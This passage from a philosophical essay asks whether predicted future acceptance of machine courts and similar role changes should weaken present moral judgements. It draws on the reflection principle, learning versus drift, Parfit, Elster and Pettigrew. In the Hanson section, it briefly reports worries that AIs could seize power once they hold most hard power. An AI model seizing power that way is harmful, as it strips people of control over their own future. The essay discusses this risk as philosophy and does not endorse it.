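The same difficulty arises with roles. After a century of machine courts, people might still say that everyone is entitled to judgement by their peers, but mean judgement under laws that their peers can change. They would have kept the value if it is about citizens controlling the power to punish, but lost it if it is about a defendant facing other human beings. Danaher similarly says that people can stay committed to an abstract value, such as justice, while developing different concrete versions of it. Polls about roles measure the concrete versions,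 so opinion on a role can reverse while the value behind it stays the same, as happened with life insurance.

van de Poel and Kudina's account also leaves open whether a change is an improvement, which is a separate question. People use values to decide whether they have resolved a situation, and those values may have changed during the inquiry. The people in the example might feel that machine courts had settled every problem because they no longer cared about something the courts had taken away.

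### Which future values are realistic

Danaher complains that studies of the future often assume enormous technological change but hardly any change in values. He therefore proposes axiological futurism, the systematic study of the values that future civilisations might hold and how those values might change. (Axiology is the theory of what is good and bad.) He compares this to scenario planning because the aim is to map a range of possibilities rather than predict which one will happen.

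One objection is that people are stuck inside their own moral outlook. They have difficulty imagining a world where their usual moral rules don't apply, which psychologists and philosophers call imaginative resistance. Danaher replies that historians and anthropologists regularly describe outlooks they don't share, much as a historian of science can understand an abandoned theory without believing it. But he grants that the objection is stronger against evaluating other values than against describing them. A reader may easily describe people who don't mind machine courts and still not see the appeal of their outlook. Some of the reader's unease about the courts may then come from the difficulty of imagining them rather than from anything wrong with them.

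The range of conceivable values is also enormous. Danaher mentions a world in which the only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees. To rule out such cases, Hopster (2022) argues in *Future value change* that a realistic possibility must be consistent with what people know and have positive support, such as a known mechanism for the change or a historical precedent. He also thinks Danaher relies too much on a fixed list of possible goods, since a list drawn up before sustainability became a value might have left it out.

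By Hopster's test, a future in which nobody minds machine verdicts is a realistic possibility. Social role theory explains how attitudes could change in that way, and the polls about women are a partial precedent. But it is also realistic that people will insist on human judges more strongly than they do now. Hopster points out that practices can gain moral significance as well as lose it. Western societies have come to treat carbon emissions as a moral matter, while having children outside marriage has lost most of the stigma it once carried in England. Growing concern about AI could similarly lead people to see human judgement as more important. History therefore gives a reason to expect some change in intuitions about roles, but much less reason to expect people to become more accepting of machines.

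For practical planning, Hopster suggests paying particular attention to realistic possibilities that would be especially harmful, even when nobody can say how likely they are. He takes the idea from climate science, where researchers also have to advise on risks they cannot put a probability on.

### Predicting one's own values

People may also expect too little change in themselves. For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson recruited most of their participants through the website of a French television programme. In the study of values, 2,717 adults rated how important ten basic values, such as security and success, were to them. Some then rated the values as they thought they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers compared predictions and memories of the same decade of life, such as 30-year-olds' predictions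 and 40-year-olds' memories.

People of every age group predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. In the researchers' regressions, the effect was larger for values (a coefficient of 0.46) than for personality (0.14) or for preferences such as favourite food and music (0.19). It was smaller among older people but did not disappear. In a separate study of 170 people, some said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, while others said they would pay $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform in the coming week. The researchers suggest that people find it difficult to imagine how they will change and mistake that difficulty for a sign that change is unlikely.

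In *The "end of history illusion" illusion* (2013), the psychology writer Christian Jarrett objects that the study did not follow anyone over time, so participants may have exaggerated how much they had changed instead of underestimating how much they would change. Quoidbach and his co-authors had compared their personality results with a separate study that followed people for about ten years. The change participants remembered was close to the change in that study, while the change they predicted was smaller. But the other study used a different personality test, and the researchers made no such comparison for values. Jarrett also points out that someone may expect to change without knowing in which direction, so their best prediction for any single rating is that it will stay the same.

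Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, tracked 155 college students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. They measured personality and values in both groups and performance on a factual quiz in the second. On average, participants underestimated how much they would change by about 0.7 standard deviations. They also underestimated how much they had changed, by about 0.5, so exaggerated memories of past change do not seem to explain why people expect to change less in the future than they remember changing in the past. Participants mostly failed to foresee changes for the worse. They expected to improve, but on most measures roughly as many declined as improved.

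These figures probably overstate the illusion. The researchers measured actual change by comparing answers from two occasions, and someone whose values have not changed may still choose a 6 one month and a 7 the next. Such random variation is less likely when a person gives a present rating and a prediction in one sitting.

The same caution applies to a later dispute about life satisfaction. Two other psychologists had used a long-running US survey to argue that people do not underestimate how much their satisfaction will change, because average satisfaction stayed fairly stable. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) reanalysed the data in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* and found that individuals' satisfaction changed more than they had predicted, but the rises and falls cancelled out in the average. Opinion polls about roles can hide changes of mind in the same way.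 If the share of people who accept machine judges stays at 20 per cent for a decade, many people may still have changed their minds in each direction.

It is also unclear how general the illusion is. *The Psychologist* reports that Haas and Omura found it stronger in American than in Japanese participants. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) compared the beliefs of 887 Americans with data on 166,971 people in four countries. The Americans underestimated how much personality changes over a lifetime relative to other characteristics, such as income and health. But the misconception seemed specific to personality, so it may not extend to values.

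None of these studies asked people to predict how their society's values would change, and people may overestimate that change. According to Eagly and colleagues, earlier research found that people thought stereotypes about men's and women's agency had been converging and would continue to do so, but the polls showed no such convergence. The illusion therefore has limited bearing on role intuitions. It gives some reason to doubt someone's prediction that they will never accept a robot priest, but not their judgement that a robot priest would be wrong.

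### Roles that stayed with the same people

Judgements about roles can reverse within a lifetime, but these cases do not show how often that happens. People remember the arguments over women in politics, life insurance and in vitro fertilisation because opinion changed. Anyone looking for examples of change will easily overlook the roles about which opinion stayed the same. A fairer test would list the roles that people protected at some past date, without regard to what happened later, and then count how many of those views had reversed.

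Americans in 1900 would probably have listed raising children and judging crimes among the roles that belong to people. Most people still think that parents should raise their own children and that human beings should decide who is guilty. But the long agreement about verdicts is weaker evidence than it seems. Until recently no machine could have weighed the evidence in a trial, so people gave up nothing by insisting on human judges, and nobody could find out whether they would still insist if a better alternative existed.

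People have tried an alternative to raising children at home. In most of Israel's kibbutzim, or collective farms, children once slept in communal houses under the care of other members. Families gradually moved their children back home, and by the end of the 1990s the practice had almost disappeared. This is better evidence of a lasting preference, because the parents had a working alternative and gave it up. But the alternative was care by other people, so the reversal shows only that parents wanted the role for themselves.

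## Whether expected change in values discredits present ones

Suppose a reader is fairly confident that human beings should give criminal verdicts, and then learns that in three centuries almost everyone will reject that view. The sceptic thinks the reader should become less confident, because there is no reason to trust the present view more than the later one. The sceptic is treating the later rejection as evidence that the present view is mistaken, much as a second doctor's disagreement is evidence that the first diagnosis was wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on why later people will disagree.

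### The reflection principle

Philosophers have asked a similar question about a single person: if you knew what you would believe tomorrow, should you believe it today? In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed that you should. His reflection principle applies to credences, which are degrees of confidence running from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes the principle as

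Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

Here Cr₀ is your present credence and Cr₁ is your later one. Assuming that your later credence in A will be r, your present credence in A should also be r. If you don't know what your later credence will be, your present credence should be the average of the credences you might come to have, weighted by how likely you think each one is. For example, if you think you are equally likely to end up at 0.9 or 0.5, you should be at 0.7 now.

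Van Fraassen defended the principle with an argument about bets. Suppose you are 0.7 confident that it will rain on Saturday, but certain that by Friday you will be 0.9 confident. Today you would think 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, so you would be willing to sell one. On Friday you would think 90 cents fair and be willing to buy it back for that much. You would then lose 20 cents whether or not it rained. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and many take vulnerability to one as a sign that a person's credences are inconsistent.

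But sometimes the later self is a bad guide. David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows they are about to take it should not start believing that they can fly. Memory loss causes the same problem. A person eating spaghetti may know that she will later forget this meal and remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten, but that is no reason to doubt what is on her plate. Van Fraassen (1995) answered his critics by comparing most of their examples to Ulysses, who foresaw that he would not be himself when he heard the sirens. *A Non-factualist defense of the Reflection principle* (2013) reports a consensus that the principle, understood as advice about whose opinion to trust, does not apply to people who reason imperfectly.

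Briggs keeps a restricted version of the principle. It holds for people who are certain that their later evidence will be true and that they will respond to it correctly. Hardly anyone is certain of that, so Briggs adds a rule for everyone else, which is to take the later credence and subtract the amount by which they expect it to exceed what the evidence supports. In one example, a magician is so persuasive that you will become certain of whatever he tells you about a coin toss. You are 90 per cent sure that he knows the result, and if he doesn't, he will guess. There is a 5 per cent chance that he will guess wrongly, so your credence in heads now, on the assumption that you will become certain of heads, should be 0.95.

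Someone who follows Briggs's rule can still lose money to a bookmaker. A person about to take LSQ would sell a ticket on their ability to fly for pennies, then buy it back for 99 cents after taking the drug. Briggs argues that this loss shows self-doubt rather than inconsistency, because the person's present credences fit together and include a justified suspicion about the later ones.

### Learning and drift

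Briggs's closest parallel to the machine courts is a fictional university. All the professors at William James University are voluntarists about belief, meaning roughly that they think people may choose to believe things. An agnostic considering a doctorate there is 90 per cent sure that it would make them believe in God. If they think it would ruin their judgement, they have no reason to move towards belief now. If they think it would teach them to notice a kind of evidence they have been missing, they should trust the later belief before they enrol. If they expect a mixture, such as gaining real evidence but making too much of it, they should give the later belief some weight, but not full weight.

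Three centuries of machine courts would be a similar immersion. Moral learning is value change in response to good reasons or better information. Value drift is change from causes, such as habit, competition or chance, that do not depend on whether there are good reasons for the change. Later people would be learning if they gave up on human verdicts because they had discovered prejudices that no jury had ever noticed in itself, but drifting if they did so because machine verdicts were cheap and nobody knew how to weigh testimony any more.

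A change in values can have a material cause without being drift. If machines helped to end slavery, as Danaher suspects, they may have done so by removing a financial motive for ignoring arguments that were already good. People can also argue about a change for decades and still drift, if they accept only the arguments that suit them. The test for drift is whether later people would probably have kept the old judgement if it had been right.

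That test is easier to apply to some judgements than to others. *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026), a post on the blog Philosophical Multicore, argues that new facts could settle almost all moral disagreements. It excepts a few basic claims, such as that only experiences can be good or bad, and admits that nobody has a theory of what makes a good argument for such a claim. If later people reject human judges because machines convict fewer innocent defendants, we can recognise that they have learned something about competence. It is much harder to say whether they have learned anything if they reject Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's view that those who judge should also be open to judgement.

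### How far confidence should fall

Some invented numbers show how much the cause of the change matters. Suppose the reader's credence that people should give verdicts is 0.7, and the reader then learns for certain that later people reject this. Let p be the probability of that rejection if the judgement is right, and q its probability if the judgement is wrong. The reader's new credence should be

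0.7p / (0.7p + 0.3q)

| How later people reach their view | p (judgement right) | q (judgement wrong) | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| Drift | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Even odds of learning or drift | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.57 |

If later people are good at learning, their rejection of a present judgement makes it more likely wrong than right, but if their views only drift, the rejection is no evidence against it. This would be true even if drift made rejection 99 per cent likely, because p and q would still be equal and cancel out. So the sceptic cannot conclude that a judgement is doubtful because it will almost certainly change, without assuming that learning will contribute to the change.

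In the case with even odds, the reader thinks the judgement is probably right, so learning would probably have preserved it. Before hearing that later people reject the judgement, the reader should have put the chance of rejection at 38 per cent if those people learned and 60 per cent if they drifted. After hearing it, the reader should therefore lower the probability of learning from 50 to about 39 per cent. The 0.57 in the table already allows for this. But the same reasoning lets a very confident person dismiss every generation that disagrees with them. A reader can guard against this by asking how later people will form their views before asking which views they will form.

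In practice nobody can learn for certain what people will think in three centuries, and the bare possibility that they will reject a judgement is no reason to be less confident in it now. In the learning case, the reader already gives rejection a probability of 0.38. If later people kept the judgement, the reader's credence should rise to about 0.90. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results average to the reader's present credence of 0.7, as the reflection principle requires. Credence should fall only when something makes rejection more likely than the reader had assumed. A trustworthy forecast of a 90 per cent chance of rejection would lower it to about 0.42 in the learning case and about 0.60 in the case with even odds.

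The source of the forecast also matters. Suppose the reader lowered their confidence from 0.8 to 0.7 after reading Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument that AI judges could serve democratic ends by other means. The reader then predicts that later people will reject human verdicts because they will find this argument convincing. If the prediction rests only on how strong the reader finds the argument, lowering their confidence again would count the argument twice.

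Briggs also discusses a scientist at a small-town university who thinks they have made a great discovery. The scientist knows that most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs thinks that a scientist who expects true and unmisleading evidence should already share the doubt. This doesn't count the same evidence twice, because the forecast comes from what happened to other scientists rather than from a flaw that this one had already spotted. A forecast about human judges would need a similar basis, such as a record of what happened to other judgements about roles when people learned more.

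### Disagreement without learning

The same reasoning can apply to the people in the example, although they are not the reader's later self. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, treats a future self as one kind of adviser. If you defer completely to how an adviser responds to evidence, you should believe roughly what you expect she would believe if she also had any evidence that you have and she lacks. This condition matters for the courts and hospices because nobody there has been a juror or a nurse. Even a reader who trusted later people's judgement completely should ask what they would think if they also knew what present jurors and nurses know.

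The sceptic could make a bolder argument that does not depend on later people having learned anything. According to *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*, people trust their own moral intuitions without positive evidence that they are reliable, so they have to extend the same trust to other people's. When two people disagree simply because their intuitions differ, both should suspend judgement. If that is right, it would be enough for later people to have a different intuition about judges, because a reader who had suspended judgement could hardly use their own intuition to condemn the courts.

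We can lose this kind of trust in other people's intuitions, though. If we found out that an advertising campaign had given someone their intuition, we would stop treating it as a reason to doubt our own. Similarly, if a forecaster predicts that human verdicts will end because machines will be cheap and people will get used to them, we have a reason to discount the later intuition. Besides, plenty of people already accept AI judges. If a clash of intuitions were enough reason to suspend judgement, the reader should have done so already, and the expected change would add little to the sceptic's argument.

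### Future-proof ethics

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, advocates "future-proof ethics", which means making decisions that will look better, after a great deal of moral progress, than those "our peer-trained intuitions" recommend. He was impressed by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's observation that people once accepted slavery and bans on homosexuality as common sense. There is similar reason to distrust intuitions about which roles belong to people, since most people probably pick them up from those around them. Karnofsky would rather apply a few general principles consistently than rely on a separate intuition for each case.

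In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky responds to the many readers who objected that later people will judge us harshly, just as we judge the past, and that these changes in values are only random. He thinks two kinds of people could make this objection. A moral realist may care only about what is objectively right, whatever later people think. Someone he calls a "super-anti-realist" cares only about the arbitrary standards of their own time. His own position lies between the two. He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares what he would think of his choices after learning and reflecting more, much as someone can regard taste in art as subjective and still want to improve their own. He calls this quasi-realism, a term philosophers usually use for a different view.

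By progress he means only changes that his reader would count as progress, whether because they come closer to an objective truth or result from better knowledge and reasoning. A future-proof choice is one that will still look good once people's ethics have improved, not merely changed. This answers the objection, but it also means that no one can tell from a forecast of later opinion alone which intuitions to drop. Someone who wants a future-proof view of machine courts has to decide whether the end of human verdicts would be an improvement, which is what they wanted to find out.

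Critics in the comments asked how anyone could tell improvement from change. One pointed out that even random change would look like progress. If a society's values took a step in a random direction every generation, the expected square of the distance between any earlier generation's values and the final generation's would be proportional to the number of steps between them. People in the final generation would therefore see their ancestors getting steadily closer to what they consider the right answer, although no one had learned anything. Other critics noted that a devout Christian from several centuries ago would look at the same history and see decline.

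The critic who raised the random walk did not think that real values change at random, and he accepted that some changes have been good. He worried that an unreliable process can produce good changes for a while. If ideas spread because they are pleasant to say and believe, this tendency could have helped gay people win acceptance and could later help a harmful idea spread. Another commenter argued that later people deserve some deference because they know how things turned out, as people now know where Nazism led. The people in the example would have this advantage in judging machine verdicts, since they could look back on centuries of them, but they would know human courts only from the archives.

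### Hanson's challenge

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that most value change has been drift, and he uses this to argue against people who fear AI. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, reconstructs the argument in three steps. First, people who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill people or seize power, and more likely to have values that would make the future nearly worthless. Second, both beliefs are false. Third, the extra fear is therefore an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

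Hanson supports the second step with two predictions. He expects AIs to be fairly human, because companies will design them to fit into human social roles and because laws and social incentives will restrain them. He also expects future humans to be quite alien. Human values have already changed enormously, which he attributes mostly to competition, contingency, and economic and technological change rather than reflection, and he expects this to continue with or without AI.

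Carlsmith finds the first half under-argued, because an AI can learn to fit into the economy without acquiring human values, and laws that protect people may not hold once AIs have most of the hard power. He takes the second half more seriously, though he suspects that Hanson overestimates how much present values would horrify ancient Greeks who had time to think about them. Carlsmith argues that if human values would drift until our descendants made a world with nothing in it that we would find valuable, even on reflection, anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to influence it more. They could do so without fixing present opinions for good, by leaving room for changes that they would endorse on reflection.

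Hanson asks, aren't we glad the Greeks failed to make their descendants more like themselves? Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. If we accidentally created people who wanted to maximise suffering, they would be glad we hadn't interfered. A better test is whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they had not made us more Greek. On one traditional view they would, because if someone could have explained to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he would have agreed and seen that preventing its abolition would be a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reason had much to do with such changes, so he cannot easily give this answer.

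Carlsmith still feels uneasy about trying to control the values of future people, and thinks Hanson is right to draw attention to that unease. But judging the world they will make is different from controlling them, and Hanson's account of history weakens the sceptic's case against using present values to judge it. If values change mostly through competition and accident, the drift row of the table applies, and learning that later people will reject human judges should leave the reader's credence at 0.7. It is hard to claim both that nearly all such change is drift and that expecting it discredits present values.

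Carlsmith's test also applies to the example. The people who live under the machine courts would be glad that nobody had banned them, but this is very weak evidence in the courts' favour. It would be stronger evidence if present people would also be glad after hearing everything their descendants could say for the courts.

### What the numbers measure

Realists and anti-realists disagree about the object of a 0.7 credence that people should give verdicts. Spohn (2023) states the reflection principle only for empirical propositions, so extending it to moral ones requires some argument.

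Realists can more easily explain why expected disagreement from later people would count against a present judgement. If there is a fact about who should judge, later people may be better placed to know it, as later astronomers are better placed to know the age of the universe. Their opinion would not make anything true, but a realist may still have to treat it as evidence. However, the realist must also explain how people come to know moral facts. If nothing connects those facts to what people believe, later people would be just as likely to reject the present judgement whether it was right or wrong, so their rejection would not be evidence against it.

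For an anti-realist, the 0.7 could be the reader's confidence that they would still hold the judgement if they knew more and thought longer. Later people's rejection of the judgement is then evidence about what the reader would come to think, but only to the extent that later people reason from concerns the reader shares. The rejection is useful evidence if it comes from descendants who care about defendants as the reader does and have decided that machines treat them better, but not if it comes from descendants who have stopped caring about defendants. Shared concerns may fade over the centuries, so the anti-realist has an extra reason to give less weight to the views of people further in the future.

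Karnofsky's super-anti-realist cannot use the table. If calling human verdicts right means only that they meet the standards of one's own time, later people's views have no bearing on whether they are right. This protects the judgement from the sceptic, but the protection is of little value, because the people in the example could make the opposite judgement by their own standards and be just as right.

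### Whether past progress earns trust

If past changes in views about roles were mostly learning, that would be some reason to expect the next change to be learning too. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Sauer makes an unusually optimistic case that social change in general is biased towards moral improvement, although he accepts that decline sometimes occurs and that progress is not guaranteed. In his account, each generation passes on its norms and institutions through filters that tend to keep the better ones. For example, scientific findings discredit beliefs about differences between groups, and people who experiment with new ways of living show others that an oppressive norm was never necessary. As societies grow, they extend the benefits of cooperation to more people on fairer terms. Institutions preserve these gains, so progress does not depend on individuals becoming wiser.

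Sauer is an anti-realist and does not think progress requires mind-independent moral facts. He also does not think societies started out disagreeing and are converging on moral truth, because he finds strong evidence that people everywhere have always agreed about basic values. If he is right about this agreement, a future rejection of human judges would probably be a dispute about how to serve justice rather than a loss of interest in it, and the reader would have more reason to take the rejection seriously.

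Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell are more guarded in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that people extend moral concern to outsiders mainly when they feel secure, and tend to withdraw it under threats such as disease, scarcity or conflict. On their view, it matters why people abandon a judgement and under what conditions, as well as when. A safe and prosperous society's decision to give up human juries after long comparison with the alternatives would be much better evidence against juries than a frightened society's decision to do so during a crime wave.

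The random walk is a problem for both books because anyone who looks back and counts improvements is judging by values that the changes produced. This judgement is least circular when people had relied on a claim that turned out to be false. Someone who reserved a profession for men in 1946 because they thought men were more intelligent was wrong about the facts, and people can establish this without agreeing on whether equality is good. But new beliefs about women's abilities explain only part of the change in views about their roles.

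The people who gained from that change could also speak for themselves. Women who wanted to be lawyers could point out that they had the same abilities and ambitions as the men who kept them out, and those men had no good answer. Unless the machines in the example are persons with interests of their own, the old rule shut no one out of judging, and no one gains the role when people lose it. Past progress on roles is therefore a reason to trust later people if they conclude that machines judge more accurately, since earlier generations were wrong about this kind of question and later ones discovered the error. It is a much weaker reason to trust them if they conclude that defendants are not owed a human judge, because none of the earlier changes tested that.

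## Whose values should score a future in which values differ

Suppose a reader today and someone who lives under the machine courts agree about every fact, including how many innocent people the courts convict, how well the hospices control pain, and how people came to accept both. They could still disagree about whether this future is good, because the reader cares who gives a verdict and the other person does not. More evidence would not settle that disagreement, so anyone who wants to score the future has to decide whose values to use.

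They could use the values people hold now, the values of the people who will live there, or a mixture, or they could refuse to score it at all. (They could also use the values people would hold after ideal reflection, which raises problems of its own.)

### Present values

People rarely care about something only on condition that they go on caring about it. Someone who wants the dying to have human company wants it for the sake of the dying, and would not see a pill that made everyone indifferent to lonely deaths as a solution. Scoring the future by present values need not be selfish. Most people now want later people to be healthy, free and content, so the machine courts already get credit for their accuracy and for the contentment of the people who live under them, though contentment is only one of several things that matter.

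In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a man who takes this attitude to his own future. A young Russian socialist of the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he later asks her to consent. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document. She may feel that she can't, because the man she made the promise to is no longer there to release her.

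The person who receives a promise can normally cancel it, unless something clouds their judgement, as when a smoker who made a friend promise to withhold cigarettes begs for one. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. Parfit explains the wife's attitude by the Complex View of personal identity, on which a person's survival consists mainly of psychological links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. These links vary in strength, just as modern England is more closely connected to Victorian England than to Anglo-Saxon England. When they become weak enough, it can be natural to speak of a later self. Parfit claims only that the Complex View makes the wife's attitude more plausible, not that it proves her right.

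In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) objects that the young man breaks one of Parfit's rules. The wife can refuse her husband only if his later self cannot cancel a promise she made to his earlier self. But Parfit also holds that one self cannot bind another by a promise, and the young man has given away land that only his later self will own. The wife has probably changed over twenty years too, so her old promise may no longer bind her. Beck even suggests that she may have become her husband's widow, since marriage vows end at death and Parfit compares the loss of the young self to a death.

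Beck's objection is even stronger when the later selves are other people. Parfit notes that most of us don't think our commitments bind our children. But Beck objects only to binding a later self. The young man could leave the document unsigned and still believe that keeping the land would wrong the peasants.

His case is also easier than ours because the peasants presumably want the land, so his later self would disappoint them. But the people tried in the machine courts are among those who don't mind such courts, so present people who object on their behalf are defending a claim that the defendants don't make.

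The example becomes much harder to accept if we change the young man's ideals. Suppose he believes in serfdom, fears that he will become soft-hearted, and signs a document that stops his later self from freeing anyone. He can make the same speech about his ideals, and his wife can feel the same loyalty to the man she married. Most readers would hope that she breaks her promise. They side with the socialist because they think his ideals are better, not because he held them first. In the 1984 version of the story, which Beck quotes, the young man asks his wife to regard the older man as his "corrupted" later self, a word absent from the 1973 version. To call him corrupted is to assume that the change was for the worse, and a reader who calls the people of the machine courts corrupted assumes the same about them.

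### The values of the people who will live there

A fourteenth-century bishop who scored our century by how many people take communion would give it a low mark. Few people now would think his mark had much to do with how well their lives were going. They are the ones who have to live in this century, and they know far more about it than he could have imagined. People living under machine courts could make the same objection if we scored their future by our values.

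Contentment is a less convincing standard when someone has manufactured it. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the state grows children in bottles, assigns them to castes before birth, and plays recordings while they sleep so that they will like the lives it has chosen for them. Citizens have no parents and find the word "mother" obscene. A drug called soma relieves any remaining sadness. This society would score close to the maximum by the values of most of its citizens, but most readers find it horrible, and the contentment is one of the things that horrify them most.

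In the novel, asking people who have experienced both ways of life does not settle which is better, because they disagree. Linda grew up in this society and then spent years stranded on a reservation where people still marry and bring up their own children. She longs to go back. Her son John grew up on the reservation reading Shakespeare, and when he reaches London he demands the right to be unhappy.

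Parfit quotes a passage in which Marcel Proust's narrator dreads losing the friends he loves, and dreads even more that he will one day not feel the loss. Readers can react the same way when they learn that nobody in the machine courts example minds. If the inhabitants' values are the standard, their not minding means there is no loss, but by present values it may mean that they have lost something, along with the ability to miss it.

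The political theorist Jon Elster examined a less sinister way that people come to like their situation. His book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it adjusts to what is available without the person intending it. He asks why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if a lack of options has shaped those wants. One way to check whether a preference is adaptive is to ask whether people were free to choose otherwise, since a lack of options can't explain a preference for something they could have turned down. Another is to ask whether the preference would disappear if the missing option came back. People who have learned that they dislike something will go on disliking it, but the fox may want the grapes again once he can reach them.

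The people in the example fail the check for freedom, because they have no human courts to choose from. They could try the other check by opening a few such courts and letting defendants choose between a jury and a machine. If many chose the jury, their earlier contentment with machines was probably sour grapes. If few did, even after seeing both, their preference for machines would deserve more weight. But Linda still wants her old life after years without it, so conditioned preferences can pass this check. Elster treats manipulation as a separate problem from adaptation.

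Williams imagines Martians who threaten to destroy the planet unless human beings agree on a certain form of ethical life, and supposes that within a couple of generations they do. To maintain the agreement, the Martians would have to keep people afraid, destroy their power to reflect, or supply a powerful myth that justified the system. If the system ran well without any of these, Williams thinks the Martians must have given people a satisfactory way of life, though it would be satisfactory because people could live in it stably and reflectively, not because of the threat. Huxley's society fails this test because it depends on drugs, training during sleep and a ban on old books. The machine courts might pass. If people there can read about juries, argue about them and campaign to bring them back, and still prefer machines, their preference is much better evidence than the contentment of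 Huxley's citizens.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum responds to adaptive preferences by looking for a standard that does not depend on satisfaction. She describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. Nussbaum would judge their situation by ten central capabilities, or things people should be able to do and be, such as bodily health, play and taking part in political choices. She doesn't think all adaptation is bad. For example, children who want to fly like birds eventually give up the idea and are probably better off for it.

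So we need to know whether a human verdict is more like clean water or more like flying. A list of capabilities could answer this, but present people would have to write it. Nussbaum defends her list partly by pointing out that people from many cultures have discussed it and can still revise it. People three centuries from now can't join that discussion. Anyone who uses such a list to correct future people's values is therefore still relying on present values, though perhaps on the most widely shared and carefully examined ones.

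Even preferences that are neither adaptive nor conditioned can be poor evidence. In her 2009 article *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires*, Elizabeth Harman asks when people should do something because they will later be glad they did. Someone who stays home to work instead of going to the cinema, because they know they will be glad tomorrow, seems to reason well. But suppose the parents of a deaf baby are deciding whether to accept a treatment that would let him hear. If they refuse, they will come to love the person he becomes, whose life has been shaped by deafness, and they will be glad they refused. Harman thinks this gladness could be reasonable and still be no reason to refuse, because it is reasonable to be glad of what made the people we love who they are, even if another choice would have been better.

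Carlsmith points out that almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. The people of the machine courts also owe their friendships and families, and probably their existence, to the history that produced those courts, so they could reasonably be glad of that history even if the courts were no better than juries. To find out whether the courts are better, we would have to ask them how the two compare rather than whether they are glad.

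### A weighted mixture

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew faced this problem when he was deciding whether to adopt a child. He expected that becoming a parent would make him prefer being one. As he explains in LSE's *Dementia decision making and changing selves*, he didn't know whether to choose by his current values, the values he would probably come to have, or a compromise between them. He proposed an answer in his book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), which he summarises in a 2021 Open for Debate blog post of the same name. He treats himself as a collective of past, present and future selves, in which the present self decides for them all. Because those decisions affect his future selves, he owes their values some weight, though he may be allowed to give his present values a bit more. He may also owe some weight to past selves who made sacrifices for him. He thinks these duties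 don't fix the exact weights, so someone who doesn't currently want a child could rationally decide to adopt one.

Pettigrew says the same problem arises when societies think about shaping humanity's far future. His reasons for giving weight to one's past and future selves carry over fairly well to generations. Later people will live with the results of present decisions, and earlier people made sacrifices to establish fair trials. But giving weight to earlier people means giving weight to what they valued, and many of them thought only men should sit on juries. Generations are also not parts of a single person, though that may not matter much, because Pettigrew compares the weight he gives his other selves to the weight he gives other people when he makes political choices.

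Two invented futures show how a mixture would work. Future K keeps human judges and present values, and scores 8 out of 10 by those values. Future M has machine judges. It scores 3 by present values and 9 by the values of its inhabitants. Let w be the weight on present values, between 0 and 1, with the rest going to the values of whoever would live in the future in question. K scores 8 whatever w is, because its inhabitants hold present values. M scores

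3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

K therefore scores higher only if 9 − 6w is less than 8, that is, if w is greater than 1/6. Someone who gives present values even a fifth of the weight will prefer K.

But a fifth is a lot if every person counts equally. Present values would then get less than a sixth of the weight once the inhabitants of M outnumbered present people by more than five to one, which could easily happen over several centuries. Pettigrew allows present people to give their own values extra weight, but "a bit more" might not be enough to outweigh so many others.

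A mixture also gives some weight to manufactured contentment. Suppose a third future, H, resembles Huxley's. It scores 1 by present values, but its rulers have conditioned the inhabitants to give it 10, so its total is 10 − 9w.

| Weight on present values | K (human judges) | M (machine judges) | H (conditioned citizens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
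| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

With these numbers, any weight low enough for M to beat K also makes H beat both. At a weight of 0.2, K beats M but loses to H. Anyone who wants to take the inhabitants of M seriously without rewarding the rulers of H has to check how people acquired their values before averaging them. Elster's and Williams's tests could help, but applying them requires a further judgement about which causes of a preference are acceptable.

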